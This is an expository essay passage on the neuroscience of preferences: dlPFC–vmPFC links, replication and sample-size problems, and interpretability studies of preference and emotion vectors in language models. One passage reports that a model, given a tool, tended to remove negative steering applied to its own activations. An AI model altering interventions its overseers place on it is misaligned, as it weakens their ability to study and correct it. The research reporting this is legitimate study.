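Researchers had linked the dlPFC and vmPFC to self-control since 2009, when Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned dieters as they chose what to eat. *Computational approaches to predicting treatment response to obesity using neuroimaging* describes each choice as one between a food that stayed the same throughout, with average ratings for taste and health, and another that changed from trial to trial. Successful dieters weighed both health and taste, while unsuccessful ones chose mainly by taste. Hare and colleagues proposed that the dlPFC changes how the vmPFC values food, so that health counts for more.

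This connection would set a weight, as in Ana and Ben's case. If the link from the dlPFC determines how much health counts, two people who respond identically to a doughnut's taste and healthiness could still differ over whether to eat it.

*The child brain computes and utilizes internalized maternal choices*, a study of children's food choices, is loosely consistent with this. When children chose for themselves, activity in the left dlPFC and the vmPFC tended to move in opposite directions (negative connectivity). The more negative the connectivity, the lower the children's self-control scores (r = 0.42) and the higher their body mass relative to their age (r = −0.41).

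However, the dlPFC may sometimes do the valuing itself. *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects* suggests that when the vmPFC keeps responding to taste against a person's goals, the dlPFC does more to represent what each food is worth. The decisive change would then be in a region rather than in a connection between regions. The study also found signs that the effects of regulation lasted only while people were concentrating on it. If so, a dieter who refuses a doughnut may have overridden a preference for it without losing that preference.

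The direct replication of Hare's experiment, described earlier, confirmed that vmPFC activity follows food choices. This supports the claim about the region, but the claim about the link needs separate evidence.

A related finding about whole networks failed to replicate. Krönke and colleagues had measured the correlation at rest between the salience network (which includes the ACC and the anterior insula) and the central executive network (which includes the dlPFC), then subtracted the salience network's correlation with the default mode network. People with higher scores on this measure gave in to temptation less in daily life. Stein, Korb and colleagues (2025) tested this in two groups in *Salience network resting-state functional connectivity predicts self-controlled decision-making*.

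The 121 people in the first group said what they would do in 214 everyday situations, such as planning a run and finding it freezing outside. The next day they rated the short-term and long-term consequences of each action. When the two conflicted, an answer that went against the long-term consequences counted as a failure of self-control. The second group was 79 dieters who chose between foods. In both groups, people with a higher score on Krönke's measure showed worse self-control, the reverse of the original finding.

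The replication was not exact, because Krönke's participants had reported their real temptations as they occurred, while some of Stein's first group had just gone through a procedure designed to cause stress. But Stein's team had published its analysis plan for that group in advance, and if a link's apparent effect changes sign with the task or the method of analysis, the link is unlikely to be the basis of a stable preference.

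### Sitting less and liking a face more

In *Coherent Activity between Brain Regions that Code for Value*, Cooper, Bassett and Falk (2017) studied a change in behaviour outside the laboratory. They scanned 44 inactive adults reading messages about moving more and sitting less, such as advice to park in the last row of a car park. The participants wore a wrist movement sensor for a week before the scan and about a month after it.

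The researchers studied the two areas that had met all five of Bartra and colleagues' conditions, one in the vmPFC and one in the ventral striatum. They measured how much stronger the coupling between these areas was, meaning how closely their activity moved together, while people read the messages than while they rested. People with a larger increase in coupling cut their sitting time more (p = 0.036). Higher average activity in the two areas was also associated with a steeper fall in sitting over the month. Adding the coupling to a statistical model that already included this activity significantly improved the fit, so coupling helped explain the change in sitting beyond what activity alone explained.

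This result gives some support to the view that connections matter over and above regions, but it has limits. The study fitted its model to 44 people and did not test it on anyone else. The group's sitting time did not fall significantly, going from 49.9 to 48.4 per cent of waking time. Everyone received the messages, so people with strong coupling might have become more active that month even without them. Coupling between two areas involved in thinking about one's own character did not significantly predict the change, but this does not show that this link differs from the one that did.

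*Enhanced striatal and prefrontal activity is associated with individual differences* (Salomon, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, 2019) presents better evidence of a changed preference. Forty-two participants saw 40 faces, 16 times each. Whenever one of 12 particular faces appeared, a tone sounded and the participant had to press a button before the face vanished, with no reward or feedback. Afterwards, participants chose between pairs of faces they had liked about equally at the start.

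They picked the face that had come with the tone in 57.9 per cent of pairs of well-liked faces and 55.5 per cent of pairs of less-liked ones, where 50 per cent would show no effect. Among the 25 people who came back about a month later, the figures were 54.8 and 53.1 per cent. The shift is small, but the training very probably caused it, because the researchers chose which faces came with the tone.

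People whose preferences shifted more had a stronger response in the left ventral striatum to the trained faces at the end of training, and a stronger response in the vmPFC when choosing them. Average activity in face-specialised areas did not vary with the shift, which suggests that the training changed how much people liked the faces rather than how they saw them. Coupling between the striatum, prefrontal areas and visual areas also varied with the shift. But the researchers measured coupling from regions they had selected for their significant activity, so the coupling and activity results are not fully independent evidence.

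### Money now or money later

Delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it, allows a check with larger samples. Researchers often describe it with the formula

V = A / (1 + *k*D)

where A is the amount, D is the delay in days and *k* is the person's discount rate. With *k* at 0.02, 10 dollars in 30 days is worth 6.25 dollars now. With *k* at 0.005, it is worth about 8.70. Given a choice between 7 dollars today and 10 dollars next month, the first person takes the 7 and the second waits. A single number thus summarises a whole set of preferences, which makes it convenient to compare with brain scans.

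Small studies have reported strong effects. According to the review *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, van den Bos and colleagues found in 22 people that discount rates correlated at −0.66 with structural connectivity between the right dlPFC and the upper part of the striatum, and at 0.57 with functional connectivity between them. In *Interindividual Variability in Functional Connectivity as Long-Term Correlate of Temporal Discounting* (Calluso, Tosoni and colleagues, 2015), connectivity at rest was related to discounting even though the two were measured several months apart. That gap makes a passing mood or a bad night's sleep an unlikely explanation, but the study had only 25 participants.

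Larger studies of functional connectivity agree that discounting has some relation to the resting brain, but they disagree about where. Ji, Yang and Li (2024), in *Spontaneous neural activity in the three principal networks underlying delay discounting*, scanned 257 people and found that those who discounted more had less uniform local activity in the left insula and the right hippocampus. They traced the connectivity of these two regions only after identifying them this way, as Salomon and colleagues had done with theirs. Yang, Li and Hu (2022), in *The Resting-State Neural Network of Delay Discounting*, also identified the left insula by its local activity and then traced its connection with the ACC. The agreement is encouraging, but two researchers worked on both papers. Neither result involves the link between the dlPFC and the vmPFC that stood out in smaller studies.

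Results can also depend on how connectivity is measured. *Executive control network resting state fMRI functional and effective connectivity* compared people dependent on cocaine with healthy people and found that discounting was related to effective connectivity between networks but not to the functional connectivity of the executive network. Effective connectivity is estimated with a causal model, which may detect something that the correlations used for functional connectivity miss, but it also gives researchers more quantities to test and so more chances of a false positive.

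*Investigating associations of delay discounting with brain structure* has the largest sample, with 1,196 people. After the researchers adjusted for education and income, discounting had no significant relation to their measures of white matter, which contains the fibres that link regions. It was related to the volume of grey matter at the front of the temporal lobe, but so weakly that samples of the usual size would be unlikely to detect the effect. These results make the correlation of −0.66 with structural connectivity look far too strong, though they don't rule out a role for functional connectivity, which can differ between people with the same fibres.

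Differences within a single region may also matter. Bergström, Lerman and Kable (2024), in *Reduced cortical complexity in ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, found that people whose left vmPFC had a less complex shape had stronger preferences for immediate and risky rewards. Studies that measure only connections cannot detect such differences, so they cannot show that connections explain discounting better than regions do.

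### How many people are enough

Small samples exaggerate effects because only large correlations can reach statistical significance in them. The table gives the smallest correlation that would ordinarily count as significant in each sample, and the share of the variation between people it would explain.

| Study | People | Smallest significant correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voigt and colleagues | 22 | 0.42 | 18% |
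| Calluso and colleagues | 25 | 0.40 | 16% |
| Madar and colleagues | 40 | 0.31 | 10% |
| Salomon and colleagues | 42 | 0.30 | 9% |
| Cooper and colleagues | 44 | 0.30 | 9% |
| Stein and colleagues, first group | 121 | 0.18 | 3% |
| Ji and colleagues | 257 | 0.12 | 1.5% |
| *Investigating associations of delay discounting with brain structure* | 1,196 | 0.06 | 0.3% |

If the true correlation between a link and a preference were 0.1, studies of 22 people would usually find a correlation between −0.34 and 0.50. Studies that found less than 0.42 would report nothing or report a different link, and the rest would publish a correlation at least four times the true one.

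Brain-wide association studies look for correlations between differences in people's brains and differences in their abilities, symptoms or other traits. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, a researcher needs about 780 people when testing a single link, and about 3,150 when testing all 30,135 links with a threshold strict enough to prevent false positives. The title of *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) refers to this problem.

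Unreliable measurements make links between connectivity and preferences even harder to detect. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics*, a 2026 paper on a failed attempt to reproduce links between personality and connectivity, notes that fMRI measures often differ when researchers scan the same person again. If a connectivity measure correlates at 0.5 across two scans of the same people, a true correlation of 0.3 with a perfectly measured preference will appear as about 0.21, and detecting it will take about twice as many people.

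Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) argue in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that thousands of participants are not always necessary, because a model that combines many brain signals into one prediction can succeed where tests of single signals fail. Madar and colleagues used a model of this kind, so the figure of 3,150 does not apply to their study. The title of *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2024) suggests improving study design as well as enlarging samples. Experiments that compare each person with themselves, before and after a choice or with and without a tone, need fewer people to show that a preference changed. They lose this advantage when researchers ask why it changed more in some people than in others, as Voigt and Salomon did using brain scans.

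Large samples do not remove errors that affect some people more than others. When someone moves their head in the scanner, the signal changes in many places at once, so unconnected regions seem to be coupled. Suppose two regions have unrelated signals with a variance of 1, and movement adds the same disturbance to both. If the disturbance has a variance of 0.05 in a person who lies still, the regions will correlate at about 0.05. If it has a variance of 0.25 in a person who fidgets, they will correlate at 0.2. If impatient people also fidget more, researchers would find stronger apparent coupling in impatient people, and scanning a thousand people would make them more confident in that result without removing the error.

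Researchers try to correct for head movement. Stein and colleagues removed the part of the signal that tracked 12 measures of head movement, allowed for images with sudden jumps, and planned to exclude anyone in the first group whose head moved by more than half a millimetre on average between consecutive images. Such steps reduce the problem, but small movements can still affect the corrected data.

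None of these experiments changed a link while leaving the regions at either end alone. Voigt and Salomon changed preferences and only measured the brain. A more direct test would change the link and measure preferences. For example, researchers could use light to silence the endings of fibres that run from one frontal area to another in an animal, leaving the other connections of both areas intact. If the animal then ranked two juices differently, and silencing other fibres from the same area had no such effect, the link itself would help determine the preference.

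### Small patches in long chains

All of these studies assume that connections join brain regions of a certain size. An April 2026 preprint gives reasons to doubt this. In *Parallel processing chains span cytoarchitectures to organize association cortex*, Gordon, Rajesh and colleagues mapped functional connectivity in individuals with unusually long brain scans. One 21-year-old woman was scanned at rest for 477 minutes, compared with eight minutes for each of Voigt's participants.

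In most of the association cortex, the parts of the cortex not devoted to the senses or to movement, the researchers found small separate patches joined into chains. Neighbouring patches often belonged to different chains and could even show opposite patterns of connectivity. The chains were densest in the frontal lobes and largely absent from areas that handle sight, hearing and movement. They appeared in all 27 people examined this way, but most disappeared in data averaged across people, because the patches lie in slightly different places in each brain.

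Averaging the signal over a region can also hide the separate connections of smaller patches within it. Voigt and colleagues measured each region's signal in a sphere of 6-millimetre radius around the same point in everyone's brain. Suppose such a sphere in the dlPFC covers equal parts of two patches with uncorrelated signals, one correlated with the vmPFC at 0.6 and the other at −0.2. The sphere's average signal will correlate with the vmPFC at about 0.28, which is true of neither patch. In another person, the first patch might fill the whole sphere and give a correlation of 0.6. A researcher would conclude that this person had a stronger link, even though the two people differed only in where their patches lay.

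The chains also make it harder to treat regions and networks as competing explanations. A patch is smaller than most scans used to study value can resolve, and an area such as the vmPFC may contain several. But according to the preprint, what a patch handles depends more on its chain than on the type of cortex it lies in. Patches in the same chain are spread across the cortex but connect to the same place in the striatum. The chains are missing at birth and appear during the first year of life, which suggests that experience helps to form them.

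Gordon and colleagues compared the chains with brain responses to sights, movements and pain, not with choices between goods. To test whether separate chains carry the value of food and the value of money, or a single chain carries both, researchers could scan the same few people for hours while they bid.

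## Preferences inside language models

Researchers can read every unit in an artificial network, change any of them and repeat the same choice under identical conditions, whereas neuroscientists can record only a small sample of a brain's neurons or a blurred signal from all of them. If a preference is a disposition to choose one option over another, language models have preferences, because they reliably pick some tasks over others, but this doesn't show whether they like anything.

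### Layers, activations and directions

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For each token it holds a list of numbers, called activations, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer calculates something from the lists and adds the result to them. Google's Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, and each list has 5,376 numbers. The activations change with every input, while the connection weights that produce them stay fixed after training.

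Each position in the list is called a unit. A researcher could look for a single unit whose activation tracks the model's preferences, but sometimes only a combination of units tracks them. For example, suppose a model has three units and picks whichever of two tasks has the higher score, where the score is the activation of unit 1 plus that of unit 2 minus that of unit 3.

| Task | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
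|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a limerick | 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Prove a theorem | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sort a list | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Write spam | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Predicting that the model prefers whichever task makes unit 1 more active gives the right answer for three of the six possible pairs, which is no better than chance. Units 2 and 3 also predict three pairs correctly, while the weighted sum predicts all six.

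The model's preferences are spread over three units but lie along one direction in activation space, which has one dimension for each unit. The weights 1, 1 and −1 define that direction. Researchers find such directions by fitting a linear probe, the weighted sum of activations that best predicts some quantity. They can then steer the model by adding the direction to its activations. Adding 1, 1 and −1 to the activations for sorting a list gives 8, 3 and 6, for a score of 5. The model would now choose sorting a list over writing a limerick, although each activation changed by only 1.

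### A direction that predicts choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction of this kind in Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's larger Qwen-3.5-122B. They collected 6,000 tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics problems and harmful requests. They showed the model two tasks at a time, in random order, and had it choose one to complete.

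They calculated a utility for each task by finding the set of numbers that best fit these choices. In this kind of model, a task whose utility is higher than another's by one standard deviation of the noise in the comparison should be chosen about 84 per cent of the time. These utilities play the same role as subjective values in brain research.

Gilg and colleagues then fitted a linear probe to the activations at the end of each prompt, just before the model replies. They used 4,000 tasks for fitting and 1,000 for testing. On new tasks, predicted and actual utilities correlated at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When they left out a whole topic, such as coding or fiction, during fitting and then tested the probe on it, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

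A probe can predict choices without measuring any evaluation. If a model always avoids writing spam, for example, a spam detector will predict some of its choices very well. Gilg and colleagues wanted to find an evaluative representation, which encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context, and not only what the thing is like. Their probes outperformed others fitted to a separate model's representation of the tasks' content. A stronger test was to keep the task the same and change what the model favoured.

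In one test, the researchers added an instruction such as "you adore cheese". The change in the probe's scores for tasks about the subject of the instruction correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. In another test, they changed one sentence about the character's interests in a ten-sentence biography. In Gemma, the probe picked out the matching task from 50 candidates in 36 of 40 comparisons.

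The researchers also told the model to play an evil character. The probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones on the same topics under the default assistant, but 1.15 points above them under the evil character. With a probe fitted to the text's content, the gap narrowed but did not reverse. This is good evidence of evaluation in Gemma, but only when the researchers read the activations after a reply that carried out the request. In Qwen, the gap shrank without reversing.

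### Changing the choice

To test whether the direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's layer 23 activations on the words of one task and subtracted it from those on the words of another, for 150 pairs of tasks. At the strongest settings, 6 per cent of the average size of the activations, the model chose a task about 99 per cent of the time when they added the direction on its words and about 1 per cent when they subtracted it. Random directions of the same size had no effect. Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. The researchers chose the strongest setting after seeing the results, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on that choice.

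The effect was concentrated in layers 17 to 26, but the probe predicted utilities best at layer 32. The place where a preference is easiest to read is therefore not necessarily where changing it has the most influence. The same could be true of the value signals that scanners detect in the vmPFC.

In another experiment, Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied the activations from the end of that prompt into the original run. Copying them at a single layer changed almost nothing up to layer 24, reversed more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, and again changed almost nothing from layer 35. This suggests that the model evaluates each task at the words that describe it, then stores its choice at the end of the prompt, where later layers use it, though the researchers call the evidence tentative. That would resemble the good-based model of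 human choice, in which the brain values the goods before it compares them.

Steering hardly worked in Qwen, even though the probe was more accurate there than in Gemma. Steering at the best layer changed the probability of choosing a task by 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, and much stronger steering did little better. The Qwen test was a pilot with only ten pairs. Qwen also sends each token through only some of its weights, which may make steering along a single direction less effective. Still, the result shows that a probe can accurately read preferences from activations that barely affect the choice when researchers change them.

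### One vector, several characters

Models can play many personas, including the default assistant. Gilg and colleagues asked whether each persona has its own way of representing preferences. They used the probe they had fitted to the assistant on Gemma as it played six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character.

A probe that measured only what the assistant would like should do badly when a persona's tastes differ. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, yet the assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. This prediction is weak, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation, but has the right sign. For every other pairing of personas, probes also transferred better than the similarity of tastes would predict. Steering with the assistant's vector moved the six personas' choices from about 5 to 95 per cent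 on average.

In these experiments a prompt changed the persona, so the connection weights stayed the same. Ana and Ben preferred different drinks because their weights differed, but Gemma can have opposite preferences with identical weights, depending on the prompt. Preferences that come from further training may work differently. When Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, the assistant's probe did not predict the sadist's utilities (−0.10), or vice versa (0.05). In a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, probes did transfer to characters that others had created by training. It is unclear whether the method, the model or the character explains the difference.

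A persona's choices might also reflect obedience to the prompt more than any preference. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared the values that models express unprompted with those they express when instructed to. By "value" they mean a broad aim, such as security, tradition or power. For each value, they averaged the activations from replies that expressed it and subtracted the average for replies that did not.

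The resulting vectors for unprompted and prompted expression partly overlapped, and steering with either made the model express the aim more. The part unique to unprompted expression made replies more varied, while the part unique to prompted expression made the model follow instructions more closely, even in translation tasks unrelated to the aim.

The preference vector may therefore partly measure compliance. However, Gilg and colleagues could steer the evil persona into choosing harmless tasks, against its instructions. They accept that this does not rule out every explanation based on instruction-following.

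### Emotion vectors and preferences

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic reached a similar result from a different starting point in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. For each of 171 emotions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt it. They then averaged the model's activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions to get one vector per emotion.

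They then asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, and converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to have higher ratings (r = 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to have lower ones (r = −0.74).

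Adding the blissful vector to the words describing half of the activities raised those activities' ratings by an average of 212 points. By the usual Elo formula, an activity that had an even chance of winning a contest would then win 77 per cent of the time. Adding the hostile vector lowered ratings by 303 points. Across the 35 emotions the researchers tested, the vectors most closely correlated with preference also tended to change it most (r = 0.85).

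Much of this effect may come from a general contrast between good and bad in the vectors, and little from bliss or hostility in particular. The vectors differed mainly along a dimension from fear to joy, which correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. A shared good–bad direction would also help explain why Gilg and colleagues' probe, which they fitted only to choices between tasks, could separate true statements from false ones.

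Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the activations. The emotion vectors tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the current words, and the model could attend to earlier tokens when needed. If a model starts a new conversation with no record of earlier ones, its preferences can carry over only through its weights, much as synapses presumably preserve a person's preference for coffee during sleep.

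### Neurons for expected success

A preference vector can involve thousands of units, but Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report that far fewer can be used to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. They trained a probe to make this prediction from the model's activations before it began to answer, then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those it weighted least. The probe predicted about as well with less than 1 per cent of the units left, which they named "value neurons".

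The probe was only moderately good at predicting whether the model would answer correctly. Given one question the model would get right and one it would get wrong, the probe scored the first higher about 67 per cent of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Using question length alone gave 62 per cent. The probe's predictions were better at the end of the answer, when the model had done its reasoning.

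Xu and colleagues also found "dopamine neurons", named after brain cells that signal prediction errors. These units follow changes in the chance of success as the model works. If a step in a proof raises that chance from 0.3 to 0.8, the error signal is about +0.5. One unit peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. When they used a probe for this signal to choose among four possible next paragraphs at each stage of a solution, average accuracy on mathematics problems was 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent when they chose at random.

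Setting the top 1 per cent of value neurons to zero in a single layer of a model with 7 billion weights cut its accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2 per cent to between 1.2 and 37.0 per cent, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of random units left accuracy between 73.4 and 77.0 per cent, so the damage depended on which units were zeroed, not just how many. The damage was also fairly selective. In one layer, zeroing the value neurons cut accuracy on school mathematics from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent but had little effect on two tests of factual recall.

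Such a large loss is surprising if the units carry only an estimate of success, since people can usually still do arithmetic without knowing how well they are doing. The zeroed units may carry something else that reasoning needs. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary. They warn that a probe trained on different answers might select different units, and that some of the selected units may have unusually large activations, so that zeroing them causes general disruption. In one layer, zeroing units that they had selected in other ways for their extreme values did much less harm, which makes general disruption a less likely explanation.

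Even if the causal claim is right, expecting to succeed at a task is different from liking it. In this research a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so the "value" of a situation is only the chance of reaching a correct answer. A model could be almost certain to succeed at writing spam and still choose to write a limerick. The word "value" is confusing here because in reinforcement learning it means expected reward, not subjective value. Xu and colleagues say that their terms describe similar computational roles and do not establish a biological correspondence.

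### Localised or distributed

In the three-unit model, removing the preference direction from the activations would give every task a score of zero, so the model could no longer choose between them. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference direction from Gemma's activations, 98 to 99 per cent of its choices stayed the same. Oddly, removing random directions changed more choices. The preference direction can therefore control choices without being necessary for them.

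They suggest that many other directions contribute to the choice, much as undamaged areas may compensate in people with ventromedial damage. Removing one dimension out of 5,376 may also be too small a change to matter. When they removed the direction and fitted new probes, these predicted utilities almost as well as the originals for tasks like those they were trained on, but much less well for new topics. Gemma therefore has several signals about its preferences, and the removed one generalises best.

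How easily preferences can be decoded from a model can also change without much change in its behaviour. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on people's preferences between answers, using six methods, then used probes to distinguish preferred from rejected answers. After training with direct preference optimisation, a common method, the probes did worse in two of the models, although both models scored slightly higher than before on a test of conversation.

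| Claim | Preference vector | Value neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Predicts choices in Gemma and Qwen | Predict success, not choices |
| Specialisation | Follows evaluation when the task stays the same, but also separates true from false | Zeroing them harms reasoning more than recall |
| Necessity | Not shown; removing it barely changes Gemma's choices | Possibly necessary for reasoning; untested for preferences |
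| Control | Strong in Gemma, almost none in Qwen | Untested for preferences |
| Same signal in several places | Several directions predict utilities | Found in several layers |
| Division of labour | Gemma seems to evaluate tasks before storing a choice | Zeroing value neurons disrupts dopamine neurons in later layers |
| Connection weights | Prompts can reverse preferences without changing the weights | Many of the same units appear before and after reinforcement learning |

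Whether a signal is sparse also depends on whether one counts units or directions. A preference vector is a single direction, however many units it involves, and a researcher could turn it into a single coordinate by choosing different axes. Xu and colleagues make the stronger claim that their signal is sparse in the model's own units, which is closer to what a neuroscientist means by finding a few cells that carry value. Their result and Gilg and colleagues' can both be right, because they concern different quantities and different kinds of localisation.

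### When preferences do not affect performance

People usually work harder for things they want. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether five leading models do too. The models' preferences between entities were highly consistent across two ways of measuring them. When a simulated user asked for advice about donations, all five favoured the entities they preferred, without being told to act on their preferences.

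Preferences had a much weaker effect on performance. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred entity stood to benefit, one was less accurate, and two showed no significant difference. The researchers found no evidence that preferences affected performance on complex, multi-step tasks.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a similar gap. Seven models' choices between religions, animals, countries and policies fitted a single ranking that predicted 94 per cent of new choices, but those preferences failed to act as incentives. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences estimated from simple one-off decisions did not carry over to strategic games. *Value Leakage* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side, because how long models persisted at a task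 that led to a donation depended on who would receive it.

These failures show that a utility fitted to pairwise choices may describe a narrow disposition. In people, how much they value something tends to affect what they pay for it, how long they wait for it and how hard they try to get it, as well as whether they pick it. Gilg and colleagues' steering results concern only what a model picks when it sees two tasks side by side. The models may still have preferences despite these failures, because developers train them to do well at whatever task a user sets, and a cook who would rather eat fish can cook a steak just as well.

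### Evaluative representations and welfare

Something has welfare, as the term is used here, if things can go well or badly for it in a way that matters morally. Many philosophers think that any being that can suffer has welfare. Gilg and colleagues point out that, on some theories, an experience can feel good or bad only if the mind represents something as good or bad. On those theories, a model without such evaluative representations could not suffer, so finding one in a model removes one reason for ruling suffering out.

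Finding a preference vector does not show that the model suffers, because under these theories evaluative representations are necessary but not sufficient for suffering. A chess program gives each position a number for how favourable it is and chooses its moves by that number. If someone reversed the program's goal so that it tried to lose, its evaluations would reverse too. These evaluations would pass tests much like those for the preference vector, yet hardly anyone thinks that a chess program minds losing. Gilg and colleagues did not test for consciousness or welfare, and they do not claim that language models have experiences that feel good or bad.

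*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites an argument by two other philosophers, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini, that AI systems might have wellbeing without being conscious. If having desires is enough for wellbeing, a representation that guides choices is more direct evidence of it, though one would still have to show that the representation amounts to a desire. This is harder to show because models' preferences are only weakly linked to their efforts.

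It is also unclear whose welfare would be at stake. Gilg and colleagues argue that a subject of welfare needs broadly consistent preferences, and they think personas are better candidates than models because Gemma's preferences change with its persona. But a single vector partly predicts and strongly steers the choices of several personas, so the personas are not fully separate inside the model.

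Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tried to find out whether models act on good or bad internal states without relying on what they say about them. They proceeded as follows:

1. A model wrote short passages about two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7", with no steering.
2. The researchers had the model process the same text again, adding a positive or negative vector only during the passages about one zone.
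3. They switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

The visible text was identical in every condition, so only the stored results of the earlier computation could make a difference. In five of seven models, positive steering made the model clearly more likely to choose the steered zone, and negative steering made it less likely. Across one model's training stages, the effect was nearly absent at first and emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation. That model also tended to remove negative steering when it had a tool for doing so, but it did not tend to give itself positive steering.

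However, the effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit. Steering also changed the model's predictions of what someone who had never been to either zone would choose. The model therefore seems to have represented the zone as good or bad for anyone, rather than remembering how it felt there. Berg and Kaiser leave open whether any experience accompanies these states.

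*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) asks how researchers could rule out that an AI has only learned from its training data to respond as if it had good and bad states, without having any. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), which traced choices involving pleasure and pain inside a model, notes that associations between words, or knowledge of social norms, could explain such choices without consciousness. This difficulty remains even when researchers look inside the model. To predict what characters in a story will do, a model has to represent what is good or bad for them, and that representation could guide its choices when it plays an assistant.

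Training models on rewards that have no emotional meaning can reduce the influence of such associations. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes models that learned to move through a maze of neutral symbols. The vector for punished moves nevertheless aligned with negative emotions, and steering with it made models describe themselves in negative terms. The paper interprets this as a representation of how well the model is doing relative to its goals. But the representation existed before the maze training, so the models may have learned it from what people write about success and failure.

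## Using brain evidence to model human preferences in AI

Developers who train AI systems on human preferences usually give each possible answer one number for how much people would like it. If preferences arise from connections all over the brain, this may seem far too simple. The argument against it goes like this:

1. A person's preferences arise from connections among many brain regions, and no single region computes value.
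2. If many regions produce a preference together, then no list of scores, one per option, can describe it.
3. Developers should not use a model of preferences that cannot describe them.
4. Therefore, AI systems should not model preferences as a single score for each option.

The evidence for premise 1 is mixed, and premise 3 is too strict because a model can be useful without fitting perfectly. But the main problem is premise 2, which no fact about anatomy could establish.

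Suppose Ana had no value unit, and each of her sensory units pushed her hand directly towards one of the drinks. With her weights of 2 and 1, the bitterness unit pushes towards coffee with a strength of 2 × (8 − 3) = 10, and the fragrance unit pushes towards tea with a strength of 1 × (6 − 2) = 4. Her hand moves towards coffee with a net strength of 6. Nothing in her brain represents a value of 18 for coffee or 12 for tea, yet those scores still predict what she does. The same would be true of a hundred regions, as long as each one's push towards coffee equalled an amount that depended only on the coffee minus an amount that depended only on the tea.

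A single region can also produce preferences that no scores fit. For example, a small circuit that compared flats by counting the features on which each is better could have preferences that form a circle, as in the earlier example of the three flats. Whether scores fit depends on how the brain combines the features. They would fit if the circuit added up the sizes of the differences instead of counting wins.

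A language model's preferences can be distributed across many units and still be summarized by one score per option. Gemma's preference vector involves thousands of units, but a single list of utilities described its choices between tasks well enough for a probe to predict them.

### What a reward model assumes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these picks to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

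The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two answers. The chance of preferring A depends only on the difference s_A − s_B, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. The chance is 50 per cent when the difference is 0, 73 per cent when it is 1, and 88 per cent when it is 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

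The formula can also be written with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of preferring A divided by the chance of preferring B:

ln[P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = s_A − s_B

For three items A, B and C, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A must sum to zero, because (s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0.

A person might pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60 per cent of the time. Each log-odds is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, and the three sum to about 1.2. If a reward model treats log-odds as differences in score, they must sum to zero, so no scores can fit these choices. The model fits them best by giving all three items the same score, which wrongly predicts that the person is indifferent between them.

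This person need not have circular preferences at any one moment. Their choices pass the triangle inequality test that Yu and colleagues used with brain-damaged patients, so they could come from a ranking that changes between occasions but is always transitive. For example, the person might hold one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB on 80 per cent of occasions, and one of ACB, BAC and CBA on the rest, with the rankings in each set equally likely.

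| Choices | Sum of log-odds around the circle | Does one score per item fit? | Does a mixture of transitive rankings fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B 60%, B over C 60%, A over C 69% | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| A over B 60%, B over C 60%, A over C 60% | 0.4 | No | Yes |
| A over B 60%, B over C 60%, C over A 60% | 1.2 | No | Yes |
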